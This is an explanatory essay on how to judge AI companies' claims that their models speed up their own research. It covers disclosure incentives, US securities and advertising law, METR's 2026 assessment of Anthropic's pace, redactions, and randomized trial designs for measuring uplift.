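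OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to report indicators of AI-driven research. This could be sincere even though OpenAI would gain from it. Suppose that publishing detailed figures costs a company 3 points, because its rival learns from them, and gives the rival those 3 points. Publishing also earns the company 2 points of public trust. The company's total then depends on what both do:

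| | Rival publishes | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes | 2 | −1 |
| Company keeps quiet | 3 | 0 |

The company scores higher by keeping quiet, whatever the rival does. If both keep quiet, each gets 0, but each would get 2 if both published. Both would therefore gain from a law that made them publish, so a company could support one while saying little voluntarily. OpenAI did publish voluntarily, which suggests it saw other benefits, such as impressing investors or influencing how lawmakers define the indicators.

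How much such a law achieved would depend on its definitions. Agents succeed much more often at some kinds of work than at others, so a company free to choose its own mix of tasks could obey the law and still report a flattering success rate. If the law fixed the mix and the dates, companies could not publish those measures selectively, for example by dropping one when its trend turned unfavourable, but they would still do the counting themselves.

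### What courts and regulators can punish

A false statement in a prospectus can be expensive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The SEC reviews the filing first but doesn't vouch for its contents, and telling investors otherwise is a crime.

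Opinions get more legal protection than statements of fact. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion, such as that it never asked a lawyer. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that rule.

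Anthropic prefaced its claim about "continuously accelerating" development with "we believe". Under *Omnicare*, an investor who sued over that claim would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or had left out something important, such as an internal study that suggested otherwise. The 45x figure for code is a statement of fact that the company's records can prove or disprove. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a good reason to trust that Anthropic counted the code correctly, but it gives little reason to believe that the code made research faster, because Anthropic gave no figure for that.

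OpenAI's private funding round had no registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't cover it. Private investors can sue for fraud, but they generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Much the same standard applies to claims in an essay or a podcast interview. The same number is therefore somewhat more trustworthy in a prospectus than on a company blog.

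The SEC has also punished companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty after the SEC found that it had claimed to use AI and its clients' data to choose investments when it had no such system. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. A productivity claim would be harder to prove false. Anthropic's staff clearly use Claude, but a regulator who thought their 4x estimate was too high would first have to establish the true figure.

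Advertisers must have evidence for a performance claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced this rule against the juice maker POM Wonderful, which had advertised its pomegranate products as a way to treat or prevent heart disease and other illnesses. POM had paid for a lot of research, but the FTC found that its advertisements misrepresented the results. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld that finding and agreed that POM would need at least one randomized trial before making such disease claims again, but it rejected the FTC's demand for two.

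The evidence needed to support an advertisement depends on the claim, so software companies don't need medical trials to advertise a coding tool. But the FTC judges an advertisement by the impression it gives as well as its literal wording. Anthropic's 67% figure describes its own engineers, though a customer could easily read it as a promise about the customer's engineers. A before-and-after count from one unusual company would be weak evidence for that promise.

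### When an admission counts as evidence

If a company would publish a favourable productivity figure whether or not it was true, the figure gives readers no information, and they should keep the opinion they had. They shouldn't become more doubtful just because the company is selling shares, since a company with a real gain would advertise it too. The motive to exaggerate becomes a reason for doubt only when readers expected better evidence and the company could easily have produced it but didn't.

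Some statements deserve more trust because the company had a reason not to make them. US courts apply a similar idea to second-hand statements, which they normally exclude. They can admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had confessed and named someone else as its owner. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a statement that damage the speaker, because people often mix lies with truths.

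Anthropic's admission that its 8x count overstates the productivity gain doesn't make the 4x staff poll in the same essay any more accurate. The admission may even make the poll more persuasive, since readers tend to trust someone who has just been frank with them.

An admission that disappoints some readers can still benefit the company. In April, Anthropic argued that a 4x gain for staff meant less than a 2x gain for research. That estimate looked modest to customers, but a higher one would have put the company over its safety threshold. OpenAI's statement that its recent progress came mainly from research and computing power weakens its claims about automation, but it also gives investors a reason to pay for more chips.

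The November amendment contains one admission that costs Anthropic little and one that costs it more. That the company may soon cross its threshold sounds like a warning, but it also implies that the business plan Mowshowitz described is working. It protects Anthropic from investors who might later complain that it hid the risk. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic news report, mentions sceptics who see the filing as a mixture of disclosure and marketing for this reason. The admission that Anthropic had been slow to notice an earlier acceleration has some legal value too, but it makes the company's safety monitoring look poor. With invented probabilities, the difference could look like this:

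| Admission | Chance of publishing it if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence of a reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May soon cross the threshold | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Noticed an earlier acceleration late | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 91% |

In this example, the company would usually hide the embarrassing fact, but its admission is still the stronger evidence because a company has almost no reason to invent such a failure. METR's finding that the August risk report understated the acceleration is also consistent with the second admission. The first admission is a forecast, which can be tested by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve.

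## METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to non-public data. On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon cross its threshold, and on 5 November METR published its assessment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

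### What Anthropic let METR see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 members of staff and studied internal records. METR's list of those records, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the computing power used in training
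- the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time
- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents

This breadth is the assessment's main advantage over the company figures, each of which covers one kind of evidence. For example, a rise in benchmark scores is a sign of better research only if the company didn't also start adding chips faster, and METR could look at both scores and chip growth.

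Two Anthropic employees also met METR's team frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes nobody at Anthropic knows more than they do about measuring how much AI speeds up research. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but METR also learned to read the data partly from people who work for the company.

METR and Anthropic agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore relied on scores Anthropic had recorded, although the sample tasks gave it some idea of what the scores meant.

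Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. Still, a company that can drop a check partway through could drop one it expects to go badly. Readers know about this case only because METR disclosed it.

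METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units companies use to measure model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's need for future access is a bigger source of possible bias, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could put that access at risk. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

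METR's record suggests that it wasn't looking for a large acceleration, though it might also have had a reason to find one, since it exists to study the dangers of AI and a dramatic result attracts attention. METR published the 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down, and its staff began this assessment expecting no great change. They reasoned that improvements get harder to find as models advance, so a company needs ever more researchers and chips just to keep a steady pace. They thought a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

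### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

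The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, with the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. With released models alone, as thezvi notes, one could argue that Mythos was a single leap and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Later models help to tell a leap from a lasting change. Suppose that a company's score used to rise 10 points a year. The table shows how far it would rise after a lasting doubling of the pace, and after a single leap of 5 points followed by the old pace:

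| Time since the change | Lasting doubling | Single leap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 months | 10 points | 10 points |
| 12 months | 20 points | 15 points |

A one-time leap and a lasting change look the same after six months, and only models from the following months can show which one occurred. According to Brinsa, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change seem more plausible to METR.

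METR dated each unreleased model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The comparison with released models is fair if their dates also refer to first wide use inside the company. If the older models were dated by public release instead, and release typically came three months after staff got access, the latest "year" would contain 15 months of progress, which alone would make the pace look 1.25 times as fast.

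The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out much of the uncertainty, including that from the choice of models and from how METR turned test results into a scale. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. One important choice was the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

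An invented case shows why that assumption matters. A company's best model solves 60% of a set of tasks at the start, 75% after a year and 90% after two. Whether progress sped up depends on how many hard tasks there are compared with middling ones:

| Assumed spread of task difficulty | Progress in the second year, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers at every level | 1.0x |
| A bell curve, with few very hard tasks | 1.4x |
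| A similar curve with more tasks at the extremes (logistic) | 1.6x |

In the top row, each additional 15% of tasks requires the same gain in ability. In the other two rows, the last tasks vary widely in difficulty, so a model must improve a lot to solve a few more of them. The results are the same in all three rows, so the researcher can't tell from them which row is right.

Every variant METR tried gave a figure above 1, so the benchmarks are good evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster but weak evidence for any particular multiple. METR also drew on the internal data and interviews to reach its overall judgment of about 2x, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. That range is the team's opinion, not the result of a formula, although thezvi's summary calls it a confidence interval. Some team members disagreed even with the 2x figure.

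### Computing power and the share due to AI

METR was "confident" that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Such growth could have produced the same rise in scores without any help from AI. METR had figures for the computing power used in many areas of training.

Computing power kept growing, but that growth was already part of the earlier pace. If it continued at the same rate, it would contribute the same amount each year, and the whole speedup would have to come from something else. Suppose that scores used to rise 10 points a year, half from more computing power and half from better methods. If they now rise 19 points and computing power still contributes 5, better methods must contribute 14, or 2.8 times as much as before. On these assumptions, the improvement in Anthropic's methods sped up by more than the headline 1.9x.

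The finding concerns the chips used to train models. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company that gives each researcher more chips could find better methods sooner without any help from AI.

Hiring is another possible cause of the speedup, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest. The public numbers don't obviously support this. By Revelio Labs' estimates, Anthropic's staff grew about 2.1-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's own count for the third quarter of 2026 is 5,300, again about 2.1 times the year before. If a steady pace of progress takes steady growth in staff, that growth would have had to speed up to cause an acceleration. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two sources and counts salespeople along with researchers.

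METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share grew over time. For October 2026 it guessed, without calculating, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called its judgment substantially uncertain, and part of the evidence behind it is redacted. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

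The interviews explain how AI could have had this effect. One researcher recalled that colleagues often skipped an experiment if coding it would take a day or more, but tested far more ideas once they had AI. METR heard that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life".

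The 80% share also determines how much faster Anthropic is because of AI alone. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI made it 2/1.2 = 1.7 times as fast. The next table does the same for other values that METR would find unsurprising, and for other shares:

| Overall acceleration | AI caused half | AI caused 80% | AI caused all |
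|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3x |

In February, Amodei guessed that AI was speeding Anthropic up by 15–20%. That is close to the 80% figure in the top row. If the middle row is right, either AI's contribution grew a great deal in eight months or Amodei's guess was too low.

### The poll that averaged 12x

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported an average gain of 12x in informal Slack polls. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

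METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's two reasons: people answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. People voted by adding an emoji to a Slack message. Slack shows who added each emoji, so they could see how colleagues had voted before choosing.

The distance between 12x and 2x doesn't by itself show that the staff were wrong. Take Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, and suppose, as before, that better methods account for half of a model's improvement. Faster research then speeds up only that half:

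| Staff's true gain | Speed of research | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 6x | 2.7x | 1.8x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.5x |

A true gain of 12x would make Anthropic about 2.5 times as fast, which is within the range METR considers possible. In METR's central figures, AI alone makes the company about 1.7 times as fast, which would fit a true gain of 4x to 6x. So the staff may have overestimated by a factor of two or three, or the conversion may be off by that much. The poll can't show which, because a wide range of true gains leads to a fairly narrow range of outcomes for the company.

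The change in the answers may be more informative than their level. If staff overrate themselves by the same factor every time, the rise from about 6x to 12x would still mean their output doubled in a few months. But enthusiasm for a new model could also raise their estimates, and METR's 2025 trial gives no reason to think the error stays constant as tools change.

### What Anthropic had already told the public

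Anthropic's August risk report covered the same question. In the public version, according to Brinsa, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

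The public sentence is consistent with the central estimate of 1.97x but doesn't show how close that estimate was to 2x. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2x as easily as 1.97x. If the 1.97x estimate was about as uncertain as METR's later benchmark estimate, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2x was about 46%. Lowering the estimate by 10%, to reflect Anthropic's belief that it was too high, would still leave a chance of about 22%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

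METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As in its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but objected to how the company had described the evidence.

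Anthropic also gave figures in the system cards for its newer models. thezvi and Infobae report two of them, which fit into a sequence:

| Document | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April | Below 2x |
| Risk report, August, public version | Significantly faster, not yet 2x |
| Risk report, August, private version | 1.97x on one indicator |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5x |
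| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9x on the index, about 2x overall |

The September figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the private estimate from August. But a customer who read only the public documents would have seen "at least 1.5x" when the company had privately considered 2x plausible for at least a month. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x is easier to explain, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

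The documents may not all measure the same thing, which affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for acceleration caused by AI. By METR's central figures, the models are improving twice as fast, but AI alone accounts for a speedup of only about 1.7x. Ajeya Cotra read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in its prospectus that no current model had. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how to count the acceleration that AI didn't cause.

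The choice of baseline has the opposite effect, because staff already had some help from AI in METR's earlier period. If AI was adding 20% then, a further 1.7x would make the total about 2x compared with no AI.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. These terms were better for METR than those of its May review, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

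METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the material missing from the public version includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

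Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat reprints a fuller defence by McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would damage Anthropic commercially and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the trade-off.

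His argument is strongest for details of method, because a rival that learned how Anthropic had improved a stage of training could copy the improvement. It is weaker for a summary number, such as how much faster the algorithms are improving. A rival can't copy a number, though it could use one to decide which part of its research deserves more money. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind.

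Readers also can't infer from the redactions whether the true figure is high or low, because a company worried about its rivals would have removed the details whether they pointed to 1.3x or 3x. thezvi reads METR as implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument, and that the redacted evidence would make the case stronger. METR itself was more cautious. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If people who saw all the evidence were still unsure, it probably doesn't settle the question.

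The redactions leave readers having to trust METR, which admitted that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the access. He also backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted Congress to see the full report. Brinsa objects to the timing of disclosure as well as its content. A new model can be at work inside a company, helping to build its successor, while the public still knows only about the previous one. Oversight would matter most in the interval before outsiders learn of the new model.

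### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

METR gave reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, according to a German translation of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The true acceleration could be higher because some growth rates had recently risen further, AI is taking over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice.

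It could be lower because the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Such tasks are the easiest to train models on, since a computer can grade millions of attempts. Models may therefore be improving faster at these tasks than at deciding which experiment to run next or recognising that a result is misleading. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and said that the link to broader abilities was uncertain.

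Another reason is that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose its scores rose 10 points a year then and rise 19 points a year now, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the company's normal pace were 13 points a year, 19 would be only about 1.5 times normal. Anthropic would still have sped up, but part of the gain would be a recovery from a slow period.

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.4x instead of 1.9x when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the later rise is the scores catching up and the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9x. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace and 1.9x could still be right. The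 first explanation would matter more to anyone using the index as a warning, because it would mean that the index had failed before.

Epoch AI's analysis of public models shows that benchmark progress can speed up without much help from AI. popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, quotes Epoch's finding that the leading models' rate of improvement on its index nearly doubled in 2024, and dates that change to at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers. This speedup came close to the start of METR's baseline, so METR was probably measuring a second one on top of it. But the first speedup is a reason for caution about the cause of the second. A doubling on the index would be fairly likely whether or not AI was responsible, so METR's attribution to AI has to rest on its other evidence.

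popst also argues that the faster progress may be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a new training method uses 1% of a company's computing power, using ten times as much of it raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that by a factor of 5.5. Progress from the new method could be very fast at first and then slow down when the company can no longer afford the next step.

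METR's findings partly answer this. METR had figures for the computing power used in many areas of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, so it should have been able to see a sudden expansion of one method. It also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, chips or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of those limits changed several times during the assessment as new information arrived, and it said it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders still can't settle popst's objection.

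Measurement is becoming harder because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in its index. When a model already solves 97% of the tasks, a few faulty questions can hide an improvement or create the appearance of one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the same difficulty two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In METR's tests of public models, abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

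### How people used the result

METR's finding surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. thezvi was not surprised. He argued that the companies had been saying much the same in public for months, and that anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had been wrong to discount those statements. He has a point, since Anthropic had published figures of 1.5x and 1.7x. But it was reasonable to give more weight to a similar figure from METR, because METR could examine the data and had expected a different result, while Anthropic was about to sell shares.

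Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the assessment does. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. He also quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

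Todd's first date is easier to defend than his second. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and even steady improvement could push it past half fairly soon. But Anthropic rated none of its work as fully autonomous in August, so there was no trend in autonomous work to extend. METR likewise attributed the doubling in pace mainly to AI helping people. That pace could level off if people remain necessary for the hardest decisions, or keep rising if the early signs of autonomous work develop, which METR considered a significant risk.

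In his statement on 5 November, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would share an analysis of its pace of progress, say where it stood against its safety policy, and announce new safety and security measures. The analysis could settle one dispute without revealing research secrets if it stated whether Anthropic counts the whole doubling towards its threshold or only the part that AI caused.

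## Study designs and access terms that would make the claims credible

Anthropic could measure how much Claude helps its researchers and publish the result without revealing how it trains its models. A finding that staff finished the same kind of task in half the time with a new internal model would give competitors nothing to copy. The classic test, in which people do half their work without AI, has become hard to run because too many developers refuse to take part or withhold tasks. Anthropic could instead have staff do that half with an older model. It always has one available, and staff will accept that more readily than no AI at all.

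### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Suppose a team is about to get a new internal model. Each researcher lists the tasks she expects to do in the next two weeks and forecasts how long each will take with the current model. A computer then randomly assigns each task to the new model or the current one. The researcher does the tasks, records her hours and hands the results to a reviewer.

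Few people would refuse to use the old model, because they were using it the day before. They might still withhold a task that the new model could do overnight and the old one couldn't do at all. The company can limit this by drawing tasks from the team's existing backlog. METR, as an outsider, had to use the tasks developers chose to submit.

The trial measures the gain from one model to the next, whereas staff polls usually ask about the gain over having no AI. A company that repeated the trial with every model could multiply the results, so three gains of 1.5x would make 3.4x. Because the researchers write their task lists before they get the new model, each trial measures uplift on old tasks. Under Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions, that is a lower limit on the gain in value, so the gain in value since the first trial would be at least 3.4x. The gain from AI before the first trial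 would remain unknown.

Researchers who run several agents at once can't say how long any one task took. The company could instead assign each of their weeks to the new or old model and add up the forecast hours of everything they finish. If a researcher finishes work forecast at 60 hours in a week with the new model and 40 hours in a week with the old one, the gain is 1.5x. This design gives a smaller sample, since 20 researchers provide only 120 researcher-weeks of data in six weeks. Work begun in one week also spills over into the next.

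METR has proposed other remedies for its own trials, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a fixed task for everyone. An employer could do both more easily because it can make the trial part of the job. But the choice of a fixed task can greatly exaggerate a tool's benefit, as the web server task did in GitHub's study.

Whatever the design, the company should also ask participants how much faster they think the new model made them. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments, though it is hard to say how much surveys overestimate. Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. A company that repeated the trial with successive models could learn whether its staff overestimate small and large gains by the same factor. It could then correct the surveys it runs between trials.

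### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks depends on how much task times vary and how large a gain the company wants to be able to detect. A standard formula gives the number needed in each arm (the group of tasks assigned to one model):

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (log s)²

Here s is the speedup and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, so a new model that makes no difference has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real speedup of size s.

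Assume that σ is 0.8, so that about two thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. The formula then gives:

| True saving in time | Speedup | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11x | 905 |
| 20% | 1.25x | 202 |
| 33% | 1.5x | 62 |
| 50% | 2x | 21 |
| 75% | 4x | 6 |

The formula is unreliable for very small trials, so a company should use a few more than six tasks in the last case. The other numbers are probably too high, because researchers' forecasts explain some of the variation in task times. If forecast and actual times have a correlation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, adjusting for the forecasts cuts the number of tasks needed for a 20% saving by 36%, from 202 to about 130 per arm. The adjustment would reduce the standard deviation from the assumed 0.8 to 0.64. The confidence interval in METR's 2025 trial, which made the same adjustment, implies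 a standard deviation of about 0.6, so 0.8 is a reasonable assumption before adjustment.

Large claimed gains take little staff time to test. Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 6x as productive with Mythos 5 and about 12x with a later internal model, which implies that the later model doubled their output. A trial with 21 tasks for each model could check that. If a task takes four hours with Mythos 5 and two with the later model, the 21 tasks done with Mythos 5 would take 42 extra hours, or about one person's working week. Detecting a 20% saving on the same four-hour tasks would take about 162 extra hours. A company that describes a gain as enormous therefore can't reasonably cite staff time as its reason for not testing it.

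Having 21 researchers do two of the 42 tasks each would give a better idea of how much the whole staff gains than having two enthusiasts do 21 each. If each researcher uses both models, differences in how fast people work largely cancel out, but some people may still gain much more than others.

A company could instead randomize people, so that each uses only one model. Nobody then has a reason to hold back a particular task, but METR warns that this makes it harder to detect a gain and increases the risk that people drop out. One person's tasks resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. If each person does m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between two tasks by the same person, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks as it would if tasks were independent. With ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, it needs 2.8 times as many. Detecting a 2x speedup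 would then take about six people per arm, and detecting a 20% saving about 57.

A short trial also avoids the problem of models changing mid-study. METR's second trial ran for months, and developers moved to new tools during it. Forty-two tasks would take a team of 20 only a few days, and the company could keep both models unchanged throughout. The result would be out of date within months, but the company could repeat the trial with each new model.

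Even a trial this small would be strong evidence. It has an 80% chance of showing a significant gain if the new model really makes people twice as fast, and a 2.5% chance if the model makes no difference. A significant gain would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 32 and would raise a sceptic's confidence in the 2x claim from 20% to 89%. A result without a significant gain would lower it to about 5%. Both updates assume that the company would have published either result and that nobody broke the trial's rules.

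### Rollouts in random order, blind review and a published plan

Trials of single tasks miss the time colleagues spend reviewing and coordinating the extra work. A company can include that time by measuring whole teams. Companies often can't give everyone a new model on the same day, so they could choose at random which teams get it first. If 20 of 40 teams start eight weeks before the rest, the difference in output between the two groups over those weeks estimates the model's effect on a team. Microsoft stopped its Copilot experiment early because the control group wanted the tool. Setting a date for everyone to get access might have made the wait easier to accept.

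Forty teams are enough to detect only a large effect. If the logarithm of a team's output has a standard deviation of 0.4 after adjusting for its earlier output, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 43% and would probably miss a gain of 10%. Teams also share code, so the late teams may benefit from tools that the early teams built with the new model, which would make the gain look smaller than it is. Early teams might get more chips, which would make the gain look larger. The company should therefore keep each team's computing power fixed until the last team has access to the model.

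Faster work can also be worse. Suppose a job takes three hours with the old model and two with the new one, a speedup of 1.5x. But reviewers reject 20% of the work done with the old model and 40% of that done with the new one, and the researcher redoes each rejected job from scratch. An accepted job then takes 3.75 hours on average with the old model and 3.33 with the new one, so the real speedup is about 1.1x.

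Reviewers should judge the finished work without knowing which model the researcher used, because they may otherwise be lenient towards the model everyone is excited about. It's easier to hide which of two AI models helped with a piece of code than whether AI helped at all. The company can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the model. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. Reviewers can also roughly measure the result's value by estimating how many hours of their own team's time it was worth, but they can't easily foresee which experiments will matter a year later.

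Before the trial, the company should publicly register a plan that names the two models, the main outcome, the number of tasks and the date of publication, and commits the company to releasing the result whatever it is. Otherwise the company could run ten trials and publish the best one, or report whichever outcome looked best. Even with this rule, a company could still run an unannounced pilot and register the full trial only if the pilot went well. If the company promises to run the same trial with every new model, outsiders will notice when a result is missing.

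Publishing a detailed plan for each trial might reveal an unreleased model, so the company could file the plan under seal with a trial register and make it public when the results come out.

### What trials of tasks leave out

None of these trials can show that the company's models are improving faster. Researchers may finish tasks in half the time and then wait for chips, or spend the hours they save on experiments that don't matter. So the company also needs to measure the research itself.

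One measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Suppose that reaching a certain test score took a company 100 units of computing power in October 2024, 50 in October 2025 and 12.5 in October 2026. Efficiency doubled in the first year and quadrupled in the second. A quadrupling is two doublings, so the company's methods were improving twice as fast. The company could publish only that the rate of improvement had doubled, without revealing its methods or the amounts of computing power to rivals.

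A company can measure the same thing more regularly by training a small model every quarter with the same computing power and its latest methods. Any rise in the score then comes from better methods or data. Flagship models are unsuitable for this because each one usually takes more computing power than the last. Results from small models can be misleading, though, since some methods only help in very large training runs. A company could also tune its methods to the test, so an outside evaluator should keep some of the test questions secret.

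Faster growth in efficiency doesn't prove that AI caused it, since hiring or extra chips for experiments could have the same effect. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need quarterly records of research staff and of computing power used for experiments. Even then, nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without Claude. But if efficiency growth had sped up, staff and chips had grown at their old rate, and randomized trials showed researchers working much faster with AI, AI would be the most likely explanation.

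*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes further measures, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than pay. A rising capital share could mean that machines are taking over people's work, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company has raised more money.

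Data on how researchers spend their time is easier to interpret, because the share spent coding determines how much a coding speedup raises their overall productivity. Kwa had to assume that researchers spent half their time on code. If AI makes coding 4x faster and nothing else can replace the other work, the total speedup is 1.3x for a researcher who used to spend 30% of her time coding and 2.1x for one who spent 70%. Asking a sample of staff to keep a time diary for a week would narrow that range with little effort. The best time to do this is before a new tool arrives, because the formula uses the division of time from before the speedup.

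### A well-designed study with data nobody could check

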